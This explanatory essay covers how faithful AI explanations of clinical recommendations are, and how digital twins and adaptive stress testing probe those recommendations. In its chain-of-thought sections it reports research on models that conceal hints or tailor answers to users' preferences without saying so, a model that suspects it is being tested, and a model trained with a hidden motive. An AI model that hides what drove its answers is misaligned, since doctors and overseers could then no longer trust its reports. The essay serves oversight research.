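The physicians in the mock intensive-care room rated the AI's explanations as useful, but the researchers had written the recommendations, so no explanation could have described how an AI arrived at the doses. An explanation is plausible if it sounds like a good reason to the reader, and faithful if it describes what produced the recommendation. A doctor can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but judging faithfulness requires comparing it with the system, usually by changing something and seeing whether the recommendation changes as the explanation implies.

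Four kinds of explanation are common. Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the credit for a recommendation. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different recommendation. A chain of thought is a series of written steps, like those the radiologists saw from GPT-4. A reading of internal activity translates the numbers inside a model into terms people can interpret.

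### Dividing a dose between two measurements

A widely used method of feature attribution relies on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Here the inputs are the team, and the winnings are the difference between the dose for this patient and the dose for an average one. With n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

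The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. The term v(S) is the dose the system recommends when it receives this patient's real values for the inputs in S and average values for the rest. The second bracket is the change in dose from adding input i to S. The first bracket weights these changes so that φᵢ is their average over all possible orders of adding the inputs.

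With two inputs there are only two orders, and each weight is ½. Suppose that two invented programs set a vasopressor dose, in micrograms per minute, from blood pressure and lactate:

| Blood pressure | Lactate | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 4 | 4 |
| This patient's | Average | 10 | 14 |
| Average | This patient's | 6 | 10 |
| This patient's | This patient's | 20 | 20 |

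For program A, blood pressure's share is ½(10 − 4) + ½(20 − 6) = 10, and lactate's share is ½(6 − 4) + ½(20 − 10) = 6. The two shares add up to 16, the difference between 20 and 4.

Program B gives the same two shares, 10 and 6, but it just adds the effects of the two measurements together. In program A, low blood pressure alone adds 6 and high lactate alone adds 2, so half of the 16 appears only when the patient has both, and the Shapley value splits that half equally between them. If the lactate returns to average by morning while the pressure stays low, program A will recommend 10 and program B 14. The explanation is arithmetically exact for both programs, so the doctor can't tell from it which one she has.

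The shares also depend on who counts as an average patient. Mixing one patient's real values with average ones can produce combinations that almost no real patient has, and the system's response to them may be nonsense. Since 20 inputs form more than a million groups, software usually estimates the shares from a sample of those groups.

A counterfactual explanation would distinguish the two programs. "With average lactate, the recommended dose would be 10" is true of program A and false of program B. Software finds such statements by searching for a small change to the inputs that changes the recommendation, and anyone who can run the system on the changed inputs can check the result. There are usually many such changes, though, and a doctor who hears only about lactate won't learn that a slightly different blood-pressure reading would have mattered more. The statement also describes the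 program rather than the patient, so it gives no reason to think that lowering his lactate would help him.

Both methods work by running the system, so they can accurately show how its outputs depend on its inputs, but not why. Even an accurate attribution would therefore probably not have revealed the timing flaw in the sepsis programs.

### Reasons in sentences

Language models can give reasons in ordinary prose, which is easier to read but harder to test. They write one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it, so steps written before the answer can help produce it, much as written working helps a person with long division. But the model may not use those steps the way a reader would assume.

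*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. First, the model may settle on an answer at the start and then write a justification. Researchers test for this by planting a cue that influences the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Second, the model may need the extra computation that comes with writing more text, even though the words don't describe that computation. Researchers test for this by deleting or corrupting steps and checking whether performance suffers as expected. Third, the model may hide information in its exact choice of words, in which case its performance should drop when someone paraphrases the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning. None of these tests detects all three problems.

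In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short, corrupted and paraphrased models' chains of thought, and found that the models could still reach correct answers. More recently, Ye and colleagues found that steps after the first 70% to 85% of a chain have less and less influence on the answer. Young describes both results in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026).

The doctor may never see the chain of thought anyway. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates four things that people loosely call the model's reasoning: its internal activity, the raw text of its thinking, a summary that the provider releases instead, and the explanation on the user's screen. Each step towards the screen can lose information. For example, a provider's summary may leave out places where the model hesitated or changed its mind,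 which would have helped the doctor judge how confident to be.

### The hint test

The standard planted-cue test is the hint test. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. If 40 answers out of 100 switch and the reasoning mentions the hint in ten of those, the model's score is 25%. The test requires only a known influence and a record of what the model wrote, so researchers can run it without access to the model's internals.

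In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that biasing details in a question could sway language models' answers without appearing in their stated reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, extended the test to "reasoning models", which write a long passage of thinking before they answer. The lowest-scoring reasoning model mentioned the influence, on average, in only 25% of the cases where it had affected the answer.

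Young repeated the exercise in 2026 with 12 reasoning models that anyone can download and run. He used 498 questions and six types of hint, including a professor's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer and information the model should not have had. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. Young then searched the thinking and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint. These words appeared in both in 32.4% of cases, only in the thinking in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

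The answer, which is the text a user normally reads, left out the hint about two thirds of the time, although the model had usually mentioned it in its thinking just before. The hint appeared only in the thinking in 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B contained any of the words Young searched for. The type of hint also mattered. Models mentioned the professor in both the thinking and the answer in 58.8% of cases, but were much less open about information they should not have had.

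These figures are rough. Young counted every wrong answer that matched the hint, but models might have given some of those answers without it. His search words include "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which can appear in reasoning unrelated to a hint, and a word search also misses paraphrases.

A system in a hospital would be more likely to find a hint in the patient's record, such as a note from a consultant who always prefers less fluid, than in the question itself. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of influence in 15 models. They wrote scenarios such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and gave the model information about the user's political or ethical leanings. The model received this information either in the user's message or as identical text returned by a software tool, as if it had looked up an email.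 The researchers also varied whether the text stated the preference outright or left the model to infer it from raw messages.

When an answer followed the user's preference, all 15 models were less likely to write that they were tailoring it if the information came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The models were also less likely to disclose the tailoring if they had to infer the preference. Telling them that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. A doctor should therefore expect models to be least likely to disclose the influence of details deep in the record, where she is also least likely to notice them.

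### Why researchers get different percentages

This is partly because they count different things. Most hint tests check only whether the reasoning mentions the cue. Gema and colleagues check whether the model wrote that it had decided to act on the cue. A chain of thought that notes "the consultant prefers less fluid" and then argues for less fluid on other grounds would pass the usual test but fail theirs.

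Researchers also choose different denominators. Suppose half of a model's answers follow the user's preference, and its reasoning acknowledges the tailoring in 40% of those. Its faithfulness score is 40%, but 30% of all its answers (0.5 × 0.6) are tailored without acknowledgement. A second model that follows the preference in a tenth of its answers and never acknowledges it scores 0%, but only 10% of its answers are tailored without acknowledgement. A hospital would probably prefer the second model despite its lower score.

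Even with the same definition, faithfulness scores depend on how the transcripts are judged. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a language model acting as judge put overall faithfulness at 69.7%, while an automated pipeline that combined text matching with another model put it at 82.6%. For hints that appeal to the wish to please, the two differed by 43 percentage points. The choice of method can also reverse the ranking of hints. In an earlier study by Young, models looked least faithful about the professor's opinion when a language model judged whole transcripts, but most open about it when he searched for keywords. They may have readily named the professor without saying that his opinion had decided their answer.

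A single percentage therefore means little unless readers know how it was measured. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable. Gema and colleagues had a second model judge every transcript, and its scores were higher for every model but reproduced their main findings.

Hint tests can detect only the influences that testers think to plant. A model's explanation could include every planted hint, such as a professor's suggested answer or a leaked answer key, and still omit whatever determined the dose it recommended.

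### Faithful reasoning and useful reasoning

A hospital might reasonably care more about whether reading an AI's reasoning helps to catch bad advice than about whether the reasoning is faithful. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how well a human or machine reading the reasoning can predict or detect the behaviour that matters. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* points out that a model that reasons more clearly and a more capable reader can each improve it.

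Li and colleagues found that evidence of faithfulness is not always evidence of monitorability. In one study, a model analysed pieces of computer code for security flaws. The researchers identified a pattern in its internal activity that accompanied its stated finding of a flaw. Removing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is borderline evidence that the stated finding was related to the verdict.

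Three other language models then graded the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The graders had the code, the reasoning, the verdict and even the reference answer. They chose the right grade 42% of the time, whereas marking every analysis correct would have been right 53% of the time. Across the three models tested, the graders recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses.

In one case, all the graders accepted a model's plausible but mistaken analysis, which two human experts rejected. The program under review measured the length of a piece of text, reserved enough memory for two copies and then made the copies. The model claimed that a hidden end-of-text character could make the measured length too short, so that the copies would overflow the memory. This sounds like a classic security flaw, but the copying functions stop at the same hidden character as the measuring function,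 so nothing overflows.

In their other study, Li and colleagues found the reverse. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed because of an authority's hint, although seven analyses of the model's internal activity could not isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The reasoning may not have contributed to this success, since a simple rule that used only the final answers did just as well. The test set was also small.

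Unfaithful reasoning can still be informative. Young cites an argument for this by Von Arx and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, and his own results support it. The raw thinking contained words connected with the hint in 88% of cases, so anyone who could read it usually had a clue. Davies and Bearman also cite Mayne and colleagues, who evaluated 18 leading models and found that the models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour. The paper's title calls this a "positive case for faithfulness".

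Defenders of chain of thought also point out that hint tests use influences a model can follow without working anything out. A model can agree with a professor, for example, without mentioning him in its reasoning. To get through a complicated plan, however, it has to write out the steps. Li and colleagues attribute a version of this distinction to Emmons and colleagues, who separate reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it.

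The argument works well for detecting elaborate schemes. It is less reassuring to a doctor worried about a biased dose, because a model can defer to a consultant's note without writing out any reasoning. Models can also do a growing range of things without written reasoning.

### What the developers report

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that the model's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

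The detailed results are more mixed. OpenAI had a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what Astra had done, using its chain of thought, its actions and outputs, or both. The monitor still did much better when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and outputs. Much of the decline came from Astra writing less reasoning, sometimes almost none. When its reasoning was as long as its predecessor's, the gap between the two models mostly closed.

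It did not close on a set of health questions that OpenAI calls "Patient Opinion". When the researchers added information to the questions in a controlled test, Astra's answers shifted as a result, but its reasoning contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Astra's final answers did cite the added information more often than its predecessor's had. In Young's experiment the reasoning was more open than the answer, whereas here the answers became more open and the reasoning less so. A hospital can't assume that either the reasoning or the answer is more candid without testing the model it uses.

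The UK's AI Security Institute measured how much Astra can do without writing any reasoning. A "time horizon" expresses the difficulty of problems as the time they take a person. Astra's time horizon in mathematics was 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for the previous model.

Other developers have similar concerns. Google DeepMind has called its Gemini 4 Argon model harder to monitor than its predecessors, but says the reasoning remains legible and informative. Anthropic keeps finding some unfaithful reasoning in its own audits, though less in its more powerful models. Davies and Bearman, who reviewed these disclosures up to mid-October 2026, found that none of the three companies publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. The companies also use different methods and mostly private evaluations, so a hospital cannot compare the faithfulness of their models or easily check their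 reported results.

### Reading a model's internal activity

If models write down less of what leads to their answers, researchers can try to read their activations instead, the long lists of numbers a language model produces as it processes text. The simplest method is a linear probe. As Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains, a researcher records the activations while the model deals with cats in many contexts and averages them. The average gives a direction in the space of activations, and later activations that point the same way suggest that cats are involved. Researchers can only use a probe to look for something they have already thought of.

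More ambitious attempts to map all of a model's concepts had problems. According to the same account, different teams mapped the same model differently, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to text unrelated to religion.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate activations directly into sentences. They train one copy of the model under study to describe an activation in words, and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The idea is that if the activation can be recovered from the description, the description must contain most of the activation's information.

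The researchers score the result on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect, and their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. A description can therefore score well and still leave out what decided the answer. The reward also doesn't require the sentences to be true, or even readable. The researchers keep them readable by first training both copies on ordinary summaries and then discouraging the copies from changing too much.

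The researchers also tested whether the descriptions are related to what the model does next. When Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a rhyming couplet, a description indicated that the model was planning to end on "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted the difference between the two versions back into numbers and added these to the model's activity. The ending changed about half the time, which is evidence of a causal link, though the link is unreliable.

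Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the method's descriptions indicated in 16% of cases that the model suspected it was being tested, although it never wrote this in its reasoning. The figure was 26% on a common coding benchmark and below 1% in real conversations. Nobody can check these figures against what the model actually suspected, but they vary as one would expect, and they fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

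Anthropic also trained a model to have a hidden motive and had an automated investigator look for it. The investigator found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them. That is a large improvement, but the investigator still failed at least 85% of the time.

The descriptions sometimes mention details that aren't in the text. A reader can catch these errors by checking the text, but can't check claims about the model's reasoning the same way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. Producing the descriptions also takes a lot of computation, because the method writes hundreds of pieces of text for every activation.

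In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team explained why it had moved from trying to understand neural networks completely to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey (2026) gives in *Interpretability team priorities update* is that models now do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn internal activity into text. Lindsey considers the tools useful but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

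Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Some researchers are more hopeful about the original goal. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated in 2026 that about 90% of the units he examined in one large model each have one main function. In *I Can See Everything* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz considers this finding important but doubts that a complete understanding is close.

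### What a doctor can do with a good rationale

Suppose the system recommends giving a patient less fluid and a higher vasopressor dose. It writes that his lactate has doubled since noon, that fluid has built up in his lungs, and that similar patients do better with an early vasopressor. The doctor can conclude that there is a respectable case for the dose, but not that the system made the recommendation for these reasons, or only for these reasons. The rationale doesn't mention the consultant's note, but this is very weak evidence that the note had no influence.

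The separate claims are more useful to her than the reasoning that connects them, because their truth doesn't depend on how the system arrived at the dose. (A mathematical proof is the extreme case, since a reader can check it without knowing how anyone found it.) She can check the lactate and the scan herself. If the lactate has not doubled, she has a reason to stop, whether or not the system used that number. The faulty security analysis would have failed this kind of check, because it rested on one claim about where the copying stops, which anyone who knows the programming language can look up. The claim about similar patients is harder to check, because even if the system names a trial, she probably can't assess it in the minutes she has.

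If she suspects that the consultant's note influenced the recommended dose, she or the hospital's software can run a small hint test on this patient's case by removing the note and asking again. A language model's answers vary between runs, so the test needs several runs with the note and several without. If the dose consistently differs between the two sets, the note affected it, whether or not the rationale mentions the note.

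True claims can also mislead if others are left out. A rationale might list three accurate facts in favour of the dose and omit the patient's failing kidneys. The doctor can ask what counts against the recommendation and check those claims too. Some evidence supports questioning a model further. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) found that monitors did better when they also had the model's reasoning in response to follow-up questions. But even when the facts are correct and complete, the doctor needs to know what the dose is likely to do to this patient overnight to judge whether they justify it.

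## How is a recommendation stress-tested in a digital twin?

In a simulation, a doctor can try two different doses on a model of the patient and keep the better result, which she can't do with the real patient. She can also simulate the same night thousands of times with different things going wrong.

### What makes a simulation a digital twin

The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) defines a digital twin as a virtual model that mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a real system, receives data from that system as it changes, makes predictions and informs decisions. Measurements must correct the model, and the model's results must change what people or machines do to the real system. The term emerged around 2010 at NASA, where engineers imagined a simulation that would use one vehicle's sensor readings to mirror that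 vehicle's life.

An ordinary simulation of septic shock shows how a typical patient responds to a vasopressor, whereas a digital twin starts from this patient's condition and is updated as it changes. Liu and David (2025), in *AI Simulation by Digital Twins*, point out a further advantage, which is that when a twin lacks the data to answer a question, its operators can experiment on the real system to get them. Doctors can do only limited experiments on a patient, but they can order another blood test, or give a little fluid and watch the response.

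A system can tailor its advice to a patient without being a digital twin. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes one called Sepsis AI, which looks up the 100 past patients most similar to the current one and reports how they fared. One of its messages suggests stopping fluids and weaning the patient off all vasopressors. The system distinguishes twelve treatment plans, so on average about eight of the 100 patients received each plan. It contains no model of the patient's body, so it cannot simulate what would happen if the infusion pump stopped.

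A twin for choosing doses needs six parts:

| Part | What it is | For the sepsis patient |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated state | The system's condition now, including what nobody can measure directly | Blood pressure, heart strength, fluid in the lungs, kidney function |
| Observation model | How measurements depend on the state, and how wrong they can be | How far the monitor's reading may be from the true blood pressure |
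| Transition model | How the state changes, given the action taken | What an hour on this dose does to the heart, lungs and kidneys |
| Available actions | The choices that the twin can simulate | The possible fluid and vasopressor doses |
| Updating | A rule for correcting the state when data arrive | Revising the estimate after each reading or blood test |
| Stated uncertainty | How confident the twin's predictions are | A range for tomorrow's lactate, not just one number |

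If s is the state, a the action and o the observation, the transition model is a probability distribution p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) and the observation model is p(oₜ | sₜ). The twin uses both models to update its estimate of the state. It predicts the next state, compares the prediction with the new measurement, and computes a value between them, weighted by the reliability of each.

Suppose the twin predicts an average blood pressure of 62, give or take 4, and the monitor reads 70. If the monitor's typical error is also 4, the prediction and the reading get equal weight and the new estimate is 66. If a loose sensor raises that error to 12, the reading gets a weight of 4² / (4² + 12²) = 0.1, and the estimate rises only to 62.8.

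Updating a twin with new data improves its forecasts for real patients. Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *ICare-DT*, trained a twin on 140,473 stays in intensive care. Every hour, the twin takes in the patient's new data and forecasts whether vital signs such as heart rate will cross the average for patients in the training data. In all 12 comparisons, these forecasts were better than those the same model made for the same period at hour six of the stay. But a twin can only be as current as its data. In a sample of 400 stays, the recorded heart rate changed in 57% of hours, while creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, changed in only 4%, or about once a day. A twin's information about the kidneys may therefore be many hours old when the doctor needs it.

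### Testing tonight's dose

The first step is to update the twin with the patient's latest readings. Since the data never fully determine the patient's condition, this should produce a set of possible patients, all consistent with the measurements. In some of them the heart is a little stronger than the doctor thinks, and in others the lungs already hold more fluid.

The next step is to simulate the recommended dose and its alternatives on these possible patients. The alternatives should include what the doctor would have done without the AI, because a dose that looks dangerous on its own may still be the safest one available. Pickard, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *EHR-MPC*, show how software can do this. They trained a model on the records of 36,930 intensive-care patients from eight hospitals to predict the next event in a patient's record, much as a language model predicts the next word.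 The software inserts each of several treatments into the record and uses the model to generate the next 24 hours. It then scores each simulated future by organ failure or risk of death and picks the treatment with the best score. The process takes seconds to minutes, and the software repeats it when new data arrive. So far Pickard and colleagues have tested the system on past records and in simulation, but not on a ward.

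In that system, the twin chooses the treatment. A doctor who wants to check the choice should use a different twin, because a dose that looks best only because of an error in the model will look just as good in a test on the same model. Pickard and colleagues tried to address this by choosing treatments with a version of the model that was 40% of the way through training and scoring them with a later version. Their method still did well, but both versions had learned from the same records and could share mistakes.

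The simulation must also run long enough to show delayed harm. Extra fluid, for example, can raise blood pressure within the hour but build up in the lungs later. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* reports that letting three general-purpose language models simulate a patient's response before recommending a dose improved their recommendations on some measures and worsened them on others. The share of recommendations that counted as overdoses rose slightly for two models and from 2.2% to 2.9% for the third. The researchers found that the models sometimes chose doses that improved the patient's condition over the next few hours at the expense of longer-term outcomes. When the models also received a summary of treatment guidelines, the share of overdoses fell below its original level for all three.

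The tester then varies whatever is uncertain about the patient, such as how well his heart will cope. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) notes that vasopressors can contribute to irregular heart rhythms, and that heart failure or kidney injury can limit the use of both vasopressors and fluids, so a test should include nights on which these problems develop. The tester also varies events on the ward, where a pump may stop, a blood test may come back late, or a nurse may be busy with someone else.

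Before searching for failures, someone has to define them precisely enough for a computer to recognise, for instance as an average blood pressure below 50 for more than five minutes. The search itself can be random or directed, as the following sections explain. Its results then need comparing, and the method of comparison can change the decision. The invented figures below give the chance of serious harm overnight, in per cent, for three doses and three kinds of night:

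| Dose | Heart stays steady | Heart weakens | Infusion stops | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's: little fluid, much vasopressor | 4 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Doctor's: more fluid, less vasopressor | 12 | 22 | 10 | 22 | 8 |
| A compromise | 7 | 24 | 13 | 24 | 3 |

Regret is how much more harm a dose causes than the best dose for that kind of night. If the infusion stops, the AI's dose carries a 20% risk and the doctor's 10%, so the regret for choosing the AI's dose is 10 percentage points.

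The doctor's dose has the mildest worst case, and the compromise has the smallest maximum regret. But if the heart stays steady on 90% of nights and weakens on 8%, and the infusion stops on the other 2%, the AI's dose has the lowest average risk, at 6.4% compared with 8.5% for the compromise and 12.8% for the doctor's. Someone who cares only about average risk would therefore choose the AI's dose, while someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome would choose the doctor's. However, a strict worst-case rule ignores probability, so one extremely unlikely scenario can determine the choice.

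The doctor isn't limited to the options in the table. If the AI's dose does badly mainly when the infusion stops or the heart weakens, she could keep a second pump ready, have someone check the heart every hour, and run the test again with these precautions included. A stress test can therefore do more than a request for reasons, because it can help her accept the recommendation with conditions instead of simply accepting or rejecting it.

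### Counting failures in random runs

The simplest search is to draw each uncertain quantity at random, run the night, and repeat. Suppose that the patient comes to serious harm in 8 of 10,000 runs. The estimated failure rate is 8 / 10,000, or 0.08%. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if someone repeated the whole exercise, is

√[ p(1 − p) / n ] = √[ 0.0008 × 0.9992 / 10,000 ] ≈ 0.0003,

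or about 0.03%. With so few failures, the twin's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.16%. These figures allow only for luck in the random draws. If the twin has the patient's heart wrong, more runs will give a more precise wrong answer.

Precision depends mainly on the number of failures seen. For rare events, the standard error as a share of the estimate is about one divided by the square root of that number, so eight failures give a relative error of about 35%. Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures, which means 125,000 runs at this rate, or 100 million runs for a failure that happens once in a million nights. If there are no failures, the rule of three applies, and 10,000 clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.03%.

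Comparing two doses is harder still. Suppose the AI's dose fails in 14 of 10,000 runs and the doctor's in 8. If the two sets of runs are independent, the difference of 6 has a standard error of about 4.7, so it could easily be due to chance. Testers can make the comparison more precise by simulating both doses on the same 10,000 nights, with the same pump failures and the same changes in the heart. Suppose both doses fail on seven nights, only the doctor's fails on one, and only the AI's fails on another seven. The difference is still 6, but its standard error falls to about 2.8, so the evidence against the AI's dose is stronger, though not conclusive. The doctor can also examine the seven nights on which only the AI's dose failed, and may learn more from them than from the totals.

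### Searching for the likeliest failure

When failures are very rare, nearly all random runs end without one. Adaptive stress testing replaces the random draws with a program that learns to choose disturbances that make the system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in full.

An opponent with complete freedom would be useless, because it could make almost anything fail. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into one's lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid the crash, and it says little about the driver. The program therefore looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure:

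maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T), subject to the final state being a failure.

Here x is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a stopped pump, and p(x | s) is its probability when the system is in state s. The method uses reinforcement learning, as the AI Clinician does, but with the opposite aim. At each step the program's reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so an unlikely disturbance lowers the total more than a likely one. A run that ends in failure gets a bonus. A run that ends safely gets a penalty that grows with how far it was from failure, which guides the program toward failures. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that fail, the one with the highest total is the most probable.

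Suppose a patient would be harmed if his heart weakened (a 1 in 20 chance) and the pump then stopped (1 in 100). The combined probability is 1 in 2,000, and its natural logarithm is −7.6. He would also be harmed by six minor mishaps in a row, each with a 1 in 5 chance. That sequence has a probability of about 1 in 16,000 and a logarithm of −9.7. The program would report the weak heart and the stopped pump because that sequence is more likely, and the doctor can do something about it.

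*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives two reasons for finding the most likely failure. It reveals a failure mode that can be fixed, and its probability is an upper limit on that of any other failure. However, this limit applies only to individual sequences of events. If the most likely failure sequence has a probability of 1 in 2,000, there could still be 200 others at 1 in 10,000 each, which together would add 2 percentage points to the overall failure rate. A tester who wants to estimate that rate still has to sample.

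They also warn that the method is "not a silver bullet". It needs accurate models of everyone and everything in the scenario, and the program can settle on one kind of failure and miss a more likely one. The search may also find no failure where one exists, so finding none doesn't prove that a recommendation is safe.

### Collision warnings for pilots

Lee and colleagues tried the method on ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and advises them to climb, descend or hold their course. As in the hospital, a machine gives the advice and a person carries it out. The US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing ACAS X at the time, and gave the researchers prototypes as software whose internal workings they couldn't see. The search could run without this access because it controlled only the random numbers that determined how the simulated pilots flew.

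The researchers defined a failure as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Of 100 searches with two aircraft, 18 found a failure, and of 100 searches with three aircraft, 25 did. These figures are not accident rates, because the aircraft started in positions likely to lead to a near-collision and the program then searched for ways to cause one. Random sampling with the same computing time found no failures in encounters between two aircraft.

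In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot took to respond. The advice to climb had been right when the system gave it, but now it sent the lower aircraft up towards the other one. In some encounters with three aircraft, each received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three ended up with the same instruction. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Other failures depended on pilots flying in ways they hardly ever do. Preventing those would have meant warning pilots earlier and more often, so the designers had to weigh a very rare collision against many unnecessary alarms.

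ACAS X was to replace an older system, TCAS, so the researchers also wanted to know where the new system did worse. They used a differential version of the method, which simulates both systems side by side with the same random numbers and rewards the program for making one fail while the other stays safe. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 sequences in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. With the roles reversed, it found 39 in which only TCAS failed.

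These counts are weak evidence that ACAS X is safer, since many of the sequences came from the same few starting positions (10 for the ACAS X failures and 22 for the TCAS ones). Large random samples give better evidence. In one set of 75 million simulated encounters, the rate of near-collisions was 0.036% with ACAS X and 0.044% with TCAS. The differential search explained why ACAS X sometimes did worse than TCAS. ACAS X warns later to avoid unnecessary alarms, and in some fast-moving encounters it warned too late.

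A doctor could use a differential test in the same way, to look for the most likely course of a night in which the AI's dose harms the patient but her own dose would not. She could do this without understanding how the AI chose the dose, but she would need a believable probability for each disturbance. Those probabilities are easier to get for aircraft, whose movements radar has recorded in great numbers, than for a patient's heart on an untried dose.

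She would also need the answer quickly, and a detailed simulation can be slow. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, found a way to save time. They simulated a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing, and first searched for collisions in a crude, fast version. They then took each collision to the detailed version, started a few moments before the impact, and moved the starting point earlier as the program learned to reproduce the collision. If it repeatedly failed, they discarded the collision as a product of the crude simulation. In three comparisons, this took 6% to 44% of the detailed simulation steps that a direct search needed. The crude search also took tens of thousands of steps, so the method saves time only when those steps are much faster.

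### Twins that approve an AI's actions

In some designs, nobody reviews the simulation's results before the system acts on them. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) proposes such a control loop for data centres and the optical networks that connect them. Sensors report the state of the equipment, AI agents decide on a change, and a digital twin simulates it before the control system carries it out.

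Cruzes (2026), in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure*, applies the idea to deciding where AI computations should run. Moving a job to a site with cleaner electricity may force its data onto a longer route that is too slow for users. A simulation of the computers alone would miss this delay, but a twin that includes the network could reveal it before it affects users. The proposal also treats limits on carbon and water as absolute. A plan that exceeds a water permit fails outright, because if it only lost points, a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh the loss. A hospital could likewise reject any plan that causes a dangerous drop in blood pressure in the simulation.

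Both papers are proposals. Cruzes supports the scheme for placing computations with an analysis of scenarios, in which planning the computing and the network together had a lower environmental impact than simpler approaches. This analysis doesn't show that the twin works as a safeguard. Before relying on the twin, an operator would want to know how many harmful changes it stops and how many harmless ones it blocks. The experiment in the mock intensive-care room measured these two things for physicians. Such gaps in the evidence are common in this field. At several hearings, the National Academies committee was told that publicity about digital twins outweighs the evidence of their success.

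### A prototype twin of a nuclear crisis

The European Leadership Network has applied digital twins to decisions about nuclear weapons. Damaj (2025), in *Technological complexity and risk reduction*, reports that experts tested a prototype between October 2024 and February 2025. He argues that such twins could let governments explore how misunderstandings, technical faults or cyberattacks might escalate a crisis, and recommends that nuclear states consider adopting them. He also warns that states could use them to plan how to fight a nuclear war, which would deepen mistrust.

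*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop at which military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers used the prototype. Each group went through the same fictional crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology. The second added deepfakes, AI-generated false information and cyber disruption. The third kept these and added AI warnings at points where bias might affect the group's decision.

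Participants reported that they tended to accept the AI's output when it matched their existing views and to set it aside when it didn't. Some said the AI had given them confidence, while others said they "didn't know what it was optimising for". These are impressions from a discussion, and the report gives no measurements of whether the warnings improved decisions. Every group also went through the rounds in the same order, so they knew the crisis well by the third, and any improvement could have come from practice.

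The prototype tested how people behave, not whether a particular recommendation was safe. It also ran a fixed scenario, so it was closer to a war game than to a digital twin as the National Academies define one. An adaptive stress test of a real nuclear decision would need probabilities for how an opposing government would respond, and there is hardly any past experience to estimate them from.

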